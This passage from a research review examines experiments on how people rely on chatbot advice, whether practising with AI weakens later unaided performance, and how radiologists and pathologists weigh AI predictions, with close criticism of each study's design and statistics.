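If people follow a chatbot because they lack the time to think, a deadline should make them follow it more. In the second experiment, about half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. Everyone had the chatbot except on one randomly placed puzzle, which served as the baseline. On that puzzle, accuracy was 46.9% without the deadline and 32.6% with it.

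The 30-second deadline did not make people rely on the chatbot more. They consulted it on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% without a deadline, and followed its faulty answers 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6%. They followed its correct answers less often, 67.4% compared with 80.3%, perhaps because Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as a wrong answer and asking a chatbot takes up several seconds.

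A correct chatbot raises people's scores whether or not they are under time pressure, but there is little sign that it reduces the accuracy they lose to time pressure. Shaw and Nave conclude that it does, based on people who consulted the chatbot at least twice. When it was right, the deadline lowered these people's accuracy by about 9 points, from 80.0% to 71.3%, whereas people who rarely or never used it lost 17.5 points. But people sorted themselves into those two groups. In the analysis of all three experiments together, which includes everyone, time pressure reduced accuracy by 13.5 points both when people worked alone and when the chatbot was right.

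The third experiment tested whether incentives and feedback would make people think harder. Some of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. They overrode the faulty chatbot 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other participants, and followed the correct chatbot slightly more often. They were better than the others at telling good advice from bad.

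It is less clear that the faulty chatbot did them less harm. Money and feedback also made people much better at solving the puzzle they faced alone:

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy with faulty chatbot | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Fall in accuracy | 11.7 points | 18.7 points |
| Fall as a share of accuracy alone | 28% | 29% |
| Accuracy with correct chatbot | 68.5% | 81.0% |

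Scores fell by more points for people with payment and feedback, although the difference could be due to chance. As a share of what people could do alone, the two falls were almost identical. The higher override rate among people with payment and feedback therefore doesn't show that they had become less vulnerable to wrong AI answers. They knew more correct answers, so they rejected more of the AI's wrong ones, but they also had more correct answers to lose.

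People who received payment and feedback also gained less from a correct chatbot. The chatbot had to be right more than 53% of the time to raise their average score, compared with 31% for people who received neither. This chatbot was right about half the time, and access to it did not raise the average score of people who received payment and feedback (63.3% with it, 64.2% alone).

Shaw and Nave combined the money with the feedback, so we can't tell which of them helped. Money would help by making errors more expensive, which in the effort model is a reason to think harder. Feedback would help by showing people that the chatbot makes mistakes, which corrects their estimate of its reliability. Someone who mistakenly believes the chatbot is reliable therefore needs the feedback more than the money.

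### Questions that people could decline to answer

The film questions that Marcoccia and colleagues used avoid one weakness of the puzzles, because people would rarely have come up with the chatbot's wrong answers themselves. Few people would guess that the pirate ship in the Asterix films has a crocodile on its bow, so someone who gives that answer after reading it almost certainly got it from the chatbot.

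The five experiments had 3,132 participants, who all answered the same six questions. In the first experiment, half the participants could send each question to a live chatbot (Step 3.5 Flash, from the Chinese company StepFun). The chatbot failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so in the later experiments people who asked for advice saw one of three answers that the researchers had saved from the first. The last three experiments also paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one, and paid nothing for "I don't know". In the final experiment, the chatbot's answer appeared next to every question whether people wanted it or not, as AI summaries do above search results.

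| Experiment | Money at stake | Suspended judgment: without AI | Suspended judgment: with AI | Correct: without AI | Correct: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Live chatbot | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 2. Saved answers | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 3. Confidence ratings added | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 4. Reminders of the stakes | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
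| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 5. AI answer always shown | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The effect of AI on suspending judgment is large and consistent. It was as strong when the answer appeared without people asking as when they chose to ask for it. The rate at which people suspend judgment without AI is less stable, and was much lower in the third experiment. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that asking people how confident they were encouraged them to guess.

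The accuracy figures suggest that people mostly copied. Two of the 18 saved answers happened to match ones the researchers accepted as correct (a white football uniform and a green turtle), so someone who copied the chatbot every time would score about 11%. With no money at stake, people who had the chatbot scored between 7% and 11%. They missed most of the answers they would have known or guessed correctly on their own.

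But fewer correct answers don't always mean that people knew less. The scoring was lenient, so "a car" counted as a correct answer to the question about which vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. A person without AI who guessed "a car" was right, while a person who repeated the chatbot's answer, a 2007 Fiat 500, was wrong because the car was a Toyota. The second person may not have done any less thinking than the first.

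Before running the last three experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that having money at stake would make people more willing to say "I don't know", and that AI would weaken this effect. Money helped, but none of the three experiments supported the prediction that AI would weaken its effect. In the fourth experiment, for instance, stakes raised the rate of suspending judgment by 9 points without AI and 6 points with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. The researchers conclude that AI and stakes work largely independently.

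That conclusion is too strong for the data. An average of the three estimates, weighted by precision, suggests that AI reduced the effect of stakes by about 2 percentage points, give or take 4. The effect was only five or six points to begin with, so AI might have left it unchanged or eliminated it. Percentage points may also be the wrong scale. With AI, higher stakes raised the rate of suspending judgment from 2% to 8% in the fourth experiment and from 1% to 7% in the fifth, which are several-fold increases.

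Among people with the chatbot, accuracy was 5 to 7 percentage points higher when money was at stake. Without the chatbot, stakes made no real difference in the last two experiments and added about 6 points in the third. People who could choose whether to ask the chatbot asked a little less often when money was at stake. In the third experiment, they asked about 4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4.

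### Was it unreasonable to trust the chatbot?

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the participants weren't delegating sensibly because the chatbot was unreliable, but the participants didn't know that. They never saw the model's name, and the researchers had picked questions it would get wrong.

Given what they knew, it was reasonable for participants to trust the AI's answer. In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues put the same six questions to three leading models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three got the vehicle question wrong, but they often answered the others correctly. For example, all three correctly said that the character in the pet question had a cat. A person who had used such models before would have had good reason to expect a correct answer. This person corresponds to the woman in the effort model who takes the AI's precision to be 6 when it is really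 1. Her mistake about the AI is harmful, but she acts sensibly given what she believes.

When participants can win or lose 10 cents on each question, answering is worthwhile whenever a person thinks her answer is more likely right than wrong. If she believes the chatbot is right 60% of the time, she should answer every question and expect to earn an average of 2 cents on each. Without the payments, she gained nothing by saying "I don't know". So here too, a participant who stopped saying "I don't know" once a chatbot offered an answer may have reasoned clearly about her chances but misjudged the chatbot's accuracy.

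Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people who have just read a fluent reply set a lower threshold for what counts as knowing enough. Their confidence data fit a simpler account, in which the threshold stays the same and people feel they have passed it. With the chatbot, participants felt about three-quarters sure on average, and people that sure have no particular reason to say "I don't know". To separate the two accounts, researchers could ask people how sure they are before they decide whether to answer, then compare equally sure people with and without AI. If those with AI still answered more often, that would mean their threshold was lower.

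The effect of money on accuracy is the best evidence that something besides trust in the AI affected people's answers. The AI advice was the same whether or not money was at stake, and the payment gave participants no hint that the advice was bad. When money was at stake, people with AI recovered roughly a third of the correct answers that the unpaid group had lost with the chatbot. Some of them must have had doubts or correct hunches that they wouldn't have acted on for free. They may also have looked the films up elsewhere, which would still mean that they took more care. The other two-thirds of the loss remained. Because the stakes were 10 cents, it is unclear whether larger ones would have recovered more of it, or whether most people believed the chatbot and had no reason to look further.

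Participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments could more easily catch the chatbot's errors. They couldn't know that it was rigged either, but anyone can check an answer to a bat-and-ball puzzle by adding the two prices, whereas checking a film detail requires the film or a good memory of it. Adopting a wrong puzzle answer is therefore stronger evidence that someone skipped a check they could have made, even though a larger share of the wrong puzzle answers would have occurred even without AI.

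### Trying to observe the thinking itself

Time is the simplest measure researchers can take during a task. *PAUSE* (2026), which proposes a tool to help people reflect on their use of AI, describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with an adaptive tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent far less time on the kinds of problems AI can answer, and they later did worse on supervised questions testing retention. The drop in time is consistent with students thinking less, but the analysis compares periods rather than randomly assigned groups, and some of the time saved may only be typing. Recording where people look or what they say while reasoning aloud could show whether they read the AI's explanation and what they thought of it.

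*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), the best-known attempt to measure thinking more directly, used scalp electrodes (EEG) to record the brain's electrical activity in 54 people as they wrote essays. One group of 18 used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and the third used no tools. Each person wrote in three sessions under the same condition. Eighteen of the 54 returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had used no tools wrote with ChatGPT. The four sessions spanned four months.

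The researchers focused mainly on connectivity, a statistical measure of how strongly the signals at two electrodes are linked. They report that it was strongest in the group with no tools, weaker with a search engine and weakest with ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. In the fourth session, people who had switched from ChatGPT to writing unaided showed reduced connectivity in two EEG frequency bands, alpha and beta. Kosmyna and colleagues interpret this as under-engagement and warn of accumulating "cognitive debt".

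The experiment attracted a lot of publicity, and Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported scientists' warnings against reading too much into it. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed published criticism in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They calculate that a design like this one needs about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That is a demanding standard, but the experiment had only 54 participants, and some of its comparisons between essay topics used only two to four essays per group.

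The statistics are a more serious problem. EEG produces a separate measurement for every pair of electrodes in every frequency band, so some differences between groups will look significant by chance. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 analyses of variance, a standard test for differences between groups. Stanković and colleagues could not establish how Kosmyna's team chose these tests or whether it corrected all of them for chance findings. They also found inconsistencies in the reporting. For example, one group quoted more accurately in the fourth session according to the results section, but the other group did according to the discussion.

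The pattern is also less consistent than the summary suggests. In the beta band, the ChatGPT group had more significant connections than the group without tools. In some bands, the ChatGPT group also had stronger connectivity than the search-engine group. A connection is "significant" in this analysis if it is stronger in one group than in another, so the counts compare groups and don't measure anyone's overall brain activity.

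Even a large, flawless version of the experiment wouldn't show that lower connectivity means less thinking. Stanković and colleagues point out that lower connectivity could also reflect shifts of attention, a change of strategy or weaker motivation. The groups were also doing different things. Someone writing without tools has to find her own words, hold a half-finished sentence in her head and type it out, while someone using ChatGPT spends part of the session reading. Their brain activity should differ even if both are thinking equally hard about the arguments. To link the recordings to deliberation, researchers would have to compare people doing the same activity, or show that connectivity predicts how well someone reasons about the topic. Stanković and colleagues note that the experimenters asked participants about their arguments, which might have helped, but didn't report the results.

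The trouble with quoting also has a simple explanation, which is that people remember sentences they wrote better than sentences they pasted in. Somebody who can't quote her essay may still remember what it argued. If relying on any outside tool damaged memory, the search-engine group should also have done worse than the group without tools, but the two groups did not detectably differ. That fits with ChatGPT having supplied the wording, but how well people could quote their essays doesn't show whether it also replaced some of their reasoning.

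The researchers are more careful than much of the coverage. Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025), in *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, ask journalists not to write that chatbots make people "dumber" or "stop thinking". They say they released the paper before peer review, which had only just begun, because the subject was urgent.

Only the fourth session bears on whether an effect persists once ChatGPT is gone, and it is the weakest part of the experiment. Of its 18 participants, some lost access to ChatGPT and the others gained it, and all wrote on topics they had already written about. Nobody returned to a familiar topic with the same tool as before, so the effect of switching can't be separated from the effect of repetition. Larger experiments have since tested for lasting effects by taking the AI away partway through, and *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026)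 found that people who had used AI on maths problems did worse and gave up sooner once they had to work without it.

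## Experiments in which the AI is taken away

A person who does well with a chatbot open may or may not have learned anything from it. Researchers therefore randomly assign people to practise with or without AI, then give everyone the same test under identical conditions, without AI. If the groups' scores differ by more than luck would explain, the difference must come from how they practised.

Scores during practice can't show whether using AI reduces learning. Fan (2026) explains in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that recalling a method from memory or looking for one's own mistake slows practice down but often makes the learning last longer. If an AI does this work, a student may get more practice problems right but learn less from them.

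A low score on the unaided test can reflect lower ability or lower motivation, so researchers also have to record how often people give up. And unless people are tested beforehand, the score doesn't show whether someone has become worse or has only learned less than she would have without the AI.

### Fractions and reading passages

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, by Grace Liu and colleagues, reports three experiments of this kind with 1,222 adults recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems, starting with 3/5 + 1/4 and ending with problems that took three steps. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the right answer. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People could skip any problem,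 and their pay did not depend on getting answers right.

A larger fractions experiment, with 667 people, followed the same plan but began with three easy problems that everyone did unaided. In the reading experiment, 201 people answered five practice questions and three test questions about pairs of short, conflicting texts.

| | First fractions experiment | Larger fractions experiment | Reading experiment |
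|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 305 | 585 | 168 |
| Test problems solved after practice with AI | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Test problems solved after practice alone | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Test problems skipped after practice with AI | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Test problems skipped after practice alone | 11% | 7% | 1% |

Selective dropout makes the first column unreliable. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. People with AI could meet that standard by copying, so 6 of the 191 people in the AI group dropped out, compared with 43 of the 163 controls. This removed people who were bad at fractions from the control group but left them in the AI group. If the AI group had lost the same share, it would have lost about 44 more people. If those 44 solved none of the test problems, the rest of the AI group averaged about 75%,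 the same as the controls. That is an extreme case, but it means dropout alone could account for the whole gap.

The researchers addressed this problem in the larger experiment by using the easy opening problems to decide whom to exclude. Each group then lost about 12% of its members. They also gave the control group a sidebar with worked solutions to the opening problems, and removed it when they removed the chatbot. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, but was still statistically significant (p = 0.019, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up about 2% of the time if AI had no effect). The difference in skip rates, 0.10 against 0.07, was not significant (p = 0.239), so the largest of the three experiments doesn't establish that AI makes people give up.

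The difference in skipping was significant in the reading experiment (p = 0.008). Liu and colleagues also counted answers given in under five seconds as skips there, because nobody could have read the texts that fast. A skip defined this way is a good sign that someone wasn't trying, but the result comes from 168 people who were asked three questions each.

Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of motivation that is independent of ability. That seems too strong, since people also skip problems they don't know how to do. The researchers scored skipped problems as wrong, so skips contribute to the gap in problems solved, but they account for at most about half of it in each experiment.

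### Answers, hints and missed practice

At the end of the larger fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used the chatbot.

| | People | Test problems solved | Test problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Used AI for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Had AI but did not use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% |

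People chose for themselves how to use the AI, so these results don't establish that answers do harm and hints don't. The 37 who ignored the AI show how much that choice can matter. They practised without help, just as the control group did, yet they solved 89% of the test problems compared with the controls' 77%. The AI can't explain their advantage, because they didn't use it. They were probably better at fractions, or keener, to begin with. The groups' pretest scores didn't differ significantly, but the pretest had only three easy problems, which could hardly have revealed differences on harder ones.

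Missed practice might explain the gap between the AI group and the controls. The controls worked through a dozen fraction problems themselves and saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. Someone who typed "answer?" a dozen times got little practice, and would do worse on the test even if she was as willing to think as before. The test problems added to the controls' advantage, because in both fractions experiments one of the three, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had already appeared during practice, and another contained the same sum, 2/3 + 1/4.

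If this explanation is right, the AI still crowded out thinking during the practice, but it didn't weaken skills people already had. The scores of those who used it for answers fit this fairly well. Every pretest problem took one step, and two of the three test problems took more, so their 11-point drop from pretest to test doesn't necessarily show a loss of skill. The controls did about as well on the harder test as on their pretest, presumably because they had practised.

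Missed practice explains the reading results less well. The five practice passages covered unrelated subjects, from esports to asteroids, so they taught people nothing about the test passages. Practice may have made people better at that type of question, since its wording hardly varied, but missing that practice seems unlikely to make someone answer a question without reading it. Liu and colleagues suggest that after people watch an AI finish a task in seconds, doing it themselves feels slower and more effortful. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of. A simpler explanation would be that people were annoyed at losing the chatbot.

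Adding a third group could settle much of this. That group would spend the practice period on an unrelated task, without AI or fractions, and then take the same test. If it did as badly as the AI group, missed practice would be enough to explain the gap. If the AI group did worse than the third group, using the AI must have done some harm beyond the missed practice. Liu and colleagues say their results show, at minimum, that AI displaces practice.

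People used the AI for 10 to 15 minutes and took the test immediately afterwards. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it would grow or fade with daily use.

### School mathematics

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran a larger experiment in real classes with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, described in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. The sessions covered about 15% of the mathematics curriculum in each of three grades, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. One group practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which had the same model but, as Knowledge at Wharton explains, included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The control group had only traditional resources such as the textbook.

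GPT Base raised scores on the practice problems by 48%, and GPT Tutor by 127%. On the exam that followed, which students took without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group. The GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the control group.

The 17% loss is a share of the control group's score. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) converts it to 0.19 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread), which is about five points on a 100-point scale.

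Students were randomly assigned to get either hints or answers on request, so self-selection can't explain the difference between the two AI groups, though it might in Liu's experiment. But hints weren't the only difference between the tutor and the plain chatbot. The tutor also had input from teachers, which may have protected its users from some of GPT-4's mistakes in mathematics. PsyPost reports that students copied GPT-4's flawed answers onto their practice sheets. A current model would get far fewer school problems wrong, so part of the harm may have been specific to GPT-4. Its errors are unlikely to explain all of the harm, since the GPT-5 assistant in Liu's experiments already had the correct solutions and the AI groups there still did worse.

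The tutor's hints avoided the harm but didn't measurably improve learning. Its students solved more than twice as many practice problems as the controls but, as KQED points out, did no better on the test.

### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 software developers, most of them junior. They all used Python regularly, but none knew Trio, a library for writing programs that handle several tasks at once. Everyone completed two tasks with Trio, half with an assistant based on GPT-4o and the rest with only documentation and web search. They then took a quiz on concepts, reading code and debugging.

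The AI group scored about 50% and the control group about 65%, according to The Decoder. Engineer's Codex gives the gap as 4.15 points on a 27-point scale, or about 15 percentage points, although most reports put it at 17%. The gap was widest on the debugging questions, which test the skill a programmer most needs when an AI has written the code.

The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, which is large, but with 26 people in each group the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.2 and 1.3. Nobody in the experiment knew Trio beforehand, so the AI group learned less about it rather than losing skill they already had. Some research on doctors suggests that people can also lose existing skills, but this experiment didn't test that.

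InfoQ reports that developers who asked the AI conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) rightly notes that only the average difference between the groups with and without AI is causal, and that the contrast between ways of using AI is descriptive. That contrast also relies on splitting 26 people into smaller groups. Still, the developers who asked conceptual questions did about as well as the average person without AI, or better, which is roughly what Liu and colleagues found for people who asked for hints.

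The AI group didn't finish the tasks significantly faster than the controls, so spending too little time on them can't be the main reason the group learned less. How they used that time must have mattered more.

### Judging the news over a month

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), Rani, Danry and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab followed people for four weeks, much longer than most experiments of this kind. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which could search the web and had instructions to persuade them of the correct answer. After revising their judgments, they assessed new items without the chatbot.

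The conversations raised accuracy by about 21 points on average. But accuracy on the new items, which people judged alone just after using the chatbot, was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. The decline was almost entirely in spotting fakes. Accuracy on real items stayed about the same, so people hadn't simply become readier to call everything real.

Everyone used the chatbot in every session, so the experiment can't show whether AI caused the apparent loss of skill. The decline might have happened anyway, because people got bored or the later items were harder. The experiment used only 49 news items. Of the 105 people who signed up, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded another 10 for failing attention checks, which left 67.

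People's judgments at the start of each session, before they opened the chatbot, are a better measure of lasting skill. The accuracy of these judgments fell by 6.8 points over the month, but the margin of error ran from a 15.3-point loss to a 1.7-point gain (p = 0.127). Rani and colleagues accept that tiredness could have contributed to the steeper fall at the end of each session, and that people partly recovered between sessions.

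MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* wrongly reports that unassisted performance fell by 15 points "compared to before the study started". The 15-point fall was measured from judgments people made just after their first conversation with the chatbot. The difference from their performance before they had used it at all was 6.8 points, which chance could explain.

The experiment does show fairly well that people did not learn to judge new items better themselves, even after a dozen conversations over three sessions in which a well-informed chatbot explained why an item was real or fake.

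### Learning gains that lasted a week

Contractor and Reyes found the opposite in an experiment with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay on it. The researchers randomly chose which students could use AI. Those students had a ChatGPT account already open, and about two-thirds of them used it. Everyone then took a short test without AI and came back a week later for another test and essay, also without AI.

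| | Without AI in the first session | Gain from access to AI | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test in the first session | 56.3% correct | 6.7 points | 0.27 |
| Test a week later | 49.5% correct | 5.1 points | 0.27 |

The margins of error are wide enough that both gains could be close to zero or as large as half a standard deviation. The gains were smallest among the students with the lowest grades, at about 0.05 standard deviations.

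Students who had used AI legitimately while studying were 12.6 percentage points more likely to cheat on the test that followed. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this cheating could account for up to a third of the immediate gain. The test a week later is better evidence, because whatever students looked up during the first test's five questions would help them little with ten different ones.

Contractor and Reyes published versions of the paper in March and July 2026. The test results barely changed between versions. In March they reported a gain of 0.25 standard deviations immediately and 0.27 after a week. The essay results changed more. In March they reported that graders preferred the essays students wrote with access to AI, but in July they reported that this advantage was small and could be due to chance. The clearer improvement in the July version was in the essays students wrote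 a week after the first ones, where those who had previously had access to AI wrote in a better style and kept closer to the question. The essay results therefore deserve less confidence than the test results.

The July version also divides AI users by what they asked for. About half mainly had it explain things, and about a third mainly had it do the work. On the test a week later, those who mainly asked for explanations scored 0.29 standard deviations above the controls, and those who mainly had it do the work scored 0.19 above. Neither difference is significant on its own, and the two are too close to show that one way of using AI was better for test scores. Students also chose how to use it rather than being assigned. But even those who had ChatGPT write for them showed no sign of having learned less than the controls.

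### Other trials

In a trial by Barcaui (2025), which Fan describes, 120 people studied either with unrestricted use of a chatbot or by traditional means, then took a surprise test 45 days later. The chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower. Yizhou Fan and colleagues (2025) found that ChatGPT improved people's essays but made no detectable difference to what they knew afterwards. People in the AI group also monitored their own work less.

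Contractor and Reyes collected 13 other randomised experiments with students, and most of the results are positive or close to zero. Fischer and colleagues (2025) had 334 students in Berlin study economics textbook extracts, and those with an AI tutor throughout did 0.34 standard deviations better on an unaided exam. The LearnLM Team (2026) used Google's Gemini, in a mode designed to guide learners, in half of the weekly mathematics lessons in classrooms in Sierra Leone. After eight weeks, students in those classrooms were 0.26 standard deviations ahead of students taught as usual. Bassner and colleagues (2026) tested 275 programming students in Munich, some with a tutor that offered guidance and some with ordinary ChatGPT. Both kinds of AI helped with the exercise, but neither made a measurable difference to what students learned.

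The average across these experiments, including Contractor and Reyes's own, is a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Six of the 22 results from other teams are negative, and only the one for Bastani's plain chatbot is more than 0.07 below zero. But the average leaves out some of the clearest negative results. Contractor and Reyes counted only experiments with students, which excludes Liu's online participants and Shen and Tamkin's developers. Barcaui's trial isn't included either.

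It may also be too high because of publication bias, the tendency for experiments with positive results to be published more often. Fan cites an analysis of AI in mathematics education that found substantial publication bias, and a review of 56 studies in which only 21% had enough participants to meet minimum standards.

*The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports findings that don't fit the view that less help is better. In the study, 132 people solved puzzles by putting six objects in the right order. Everyone worked alone for eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without the option of AI help, then alone again. The AI was always right. It showed some people the position of one object and others the positions of three.

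On average, people who could see three positions did about as well afterwards as people who had no help. Those who could see only one did somewhat worse, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.08). Frequent users of the AI ended up slower and less accurate than non-users who had started at the same level, but they had chosen to rely on it. Asking for help also lost people a fifth of a point, so they may have used the AI less freely than they would use a chatbot.

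### Why the results differ

How well people perform without the AI seems to depend largely on whether it took over the work that the test later measures. In Liu's fractions experiments, the test required people to calculate, so an AI that gave answers replaced the practice they needed. Contractor and Reyes tested students on facts and mechanisms, which people can learn by reading. ChatGPT took over some of the drafting, but students could skip that and still learn most of what the test covered. ChatGPT could also explain the material to them.

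This can't be the whole explanation, because practising a skill with AI doesn't always leave people worse at it. The Middlebury students wrote slightly better essays a week later, even though some of them had drafted less themselves. Lehmann and colleagues (2025), whose experiments are among the 13, had students practise programming with ChatGPT and then write code unaided. They found gains of 0.25 and 0.42 standard deviations, although neither was significant.

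The type of help also matters, and Bastani's experiment is the best evidence for that here because it assigned the help at random. In most of the other experiments, people who asked for explanations did better than people who asked for answers, but they may have been more interested in learning to begin with. In a trial that Fan describes, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 968 participants practise empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided their attempts. The AI gave them more to think about instead of doing the task for them, and they improved by about one standard deviation.

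Incentives also differed. Contractor and Reyes told students that they would be tested and, for each correct answer, gave them a ticket to a lottery with $100 prizes. Liu's participants earned the same whatever they answered, and Shen and Tamkin's developers had to finish their tasks as quickly as possible. People who expect a test have more reason to ask the AI what CRISPR is and less reason to type "answer?" just to reach the end. Neither Liu's team nor Contractor and Reyes varied the incentives, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement incentives explain. Someone could repeat the fractions experiments and pay participants for each test problem they solve. If the gap disappeared, it would have come mostly from a lack of effort on the test, since paying people at that point can't make up for missed practice.

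How people used the time they saved may matter as much as any other factor. Students at Middlebury spent about 32 minutes learning, with or without AI. Those with AI spent a smaller share of that time writing and a larger share reading and searching. The students had little reason to hurry because they couldn't leave until 50 minutes into the session. In Liu's fractions experiments, someone who got an answer in seconds could only use the spare time to move on to the next problem.

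Contractor and Reyes caution that their result describes how much students learn in a given amount of time, and that many students outside the laboratory use AI to spend less time. Even in their experiment, students who had ChatGPT do the work spent 8% less time on the learning phase than those who used it for explanations.

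## Experiments on how people change their minds

People often ask an AI about something they already have an opinion on, such as whether a rash looks serious or whether a friend has treated them badly. They then have to decide how much its answer should change that opinion. Someone who does this well changes their opinion in the direction the evidence supports, by an amount that fits its strength, and counts each piece of evidence only once. They can also say what changed their mind, so they know what to reconsider if one of their reasons turns out to be false.

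It is easy to count evidence twice when an AI has seen the same things as its user. Suppose a doctor studies a chest scan and puts the chance of pneumonia at 80%, and an AI that reads the same scan also gives 80%. Before the scan, pneumonia was as likely as not, so the odds were 1 to 1. A reading of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. If the two readings are independent, she should multiply them:

**4 × 4 = 16, so the odds are 16 to 1, or 94%**

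If both readings rest on the same evidence, such as one cloudy patch, the second adds nothing and the right figure is still 80%. In real cases the evidence usually overlaps only in part, because the AI may also have detected details that she missed.

Shared evidence can even change whether the doctor should raise or lower her estimate. Suppose only one patient in ten has pneumonia, the doctor sees a faint patch and says 50%, and the AI says 30%. If the AI's estimate rests on independent evidence, it should push hers up to 79%, because 30% is three times the usual rate. But if the AI reacted to the same patch and rated it less serious than she did, its estimate is a reason to lower hers.

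### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

Radiologists make this mistake in practice, as Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues report in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first released in 2023). They had 227 professional radiologists read old chest X-rays, sometimes with the patient's clinical history and sometimes with predictions from CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier that uses only the X-ray. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored each reading against the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

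Seeing the AI's predictions didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average. They did take the predictions into account, since the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by about 18%. Their estimates improved when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, but got worse when it gave an intermediate probability. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI wasn't given, reduced their average error by 4%.

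To find out what went wrong, the researchers took the 68 radiologists who had read the same cases with and without AI, and compared their estimates with those of an ideal reasoner who had the same information. The model that best fits the data contains two mistakes. Radiologists treat the AI's prediction as independent evidence, even though it comes from the same X-ray they are reading. They then give it only about a quarter of the weight that independent evidence deserves. (The weight is 0.26, compared with 0.88 for their own judgment, and an ideal reasoner would give each a weight of 1.)

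These weights multiply the logarithm of the odds. With them, the doctor who starts at 50% and sees the AI's prediction of 30% raises her estimate to 59%. She has moved in the wrong direction, even though she hasn't deferred to the AI. In cases like this, seeing the AI's prediction moved radiologists' estimates about 4 percentage points further from the specialists' verdict, whereas an ideal reasoner's estimates would have moved 8.5 points closer.

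The low weight may be partly sensible. A radiologist who can't tell how much of her evidence the AI shares may reasonably discount all its predictions, and in the example where both estimate 80% because of the same patch, she should give the AI's prediction no weight. But this overlap can't fully explain the low weight. When Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model in which radiologists do allow for it, the weight on the AI was still only about half of what it should have been, and that model fitted the data worse.

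Thinking less doesn't seem to explain the mistakes either. Radiologists spent about 4% longer on a case when they saw the AI's predictions, and paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that, unless training can correct these errors, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. But CheXpert gives only a probability. A system that marked the patch and explained its reading might help a radiologist see which evidence she had already counted.

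### Pathologists under time pressure

Pathologists gave an AI more weight than this in *Stuck on Suggestions*, an experiment by Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026). Its 28 participants, nearly all of them qualified pathologists, estimated the percentage of cells that were tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the estimates with an AI's prediction on the screen. They had only ten seconds for half of the images. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

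| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Normalised weight of advice | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct judgments overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |

On average, the AI made people more accurate. They shifted their estimates about halfway towards its predictions, further than people typically shift towards another person's advice. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, people's tendency to adjust their estimates towards a number they have seen, and conclude that time pressure strengthens this effect.

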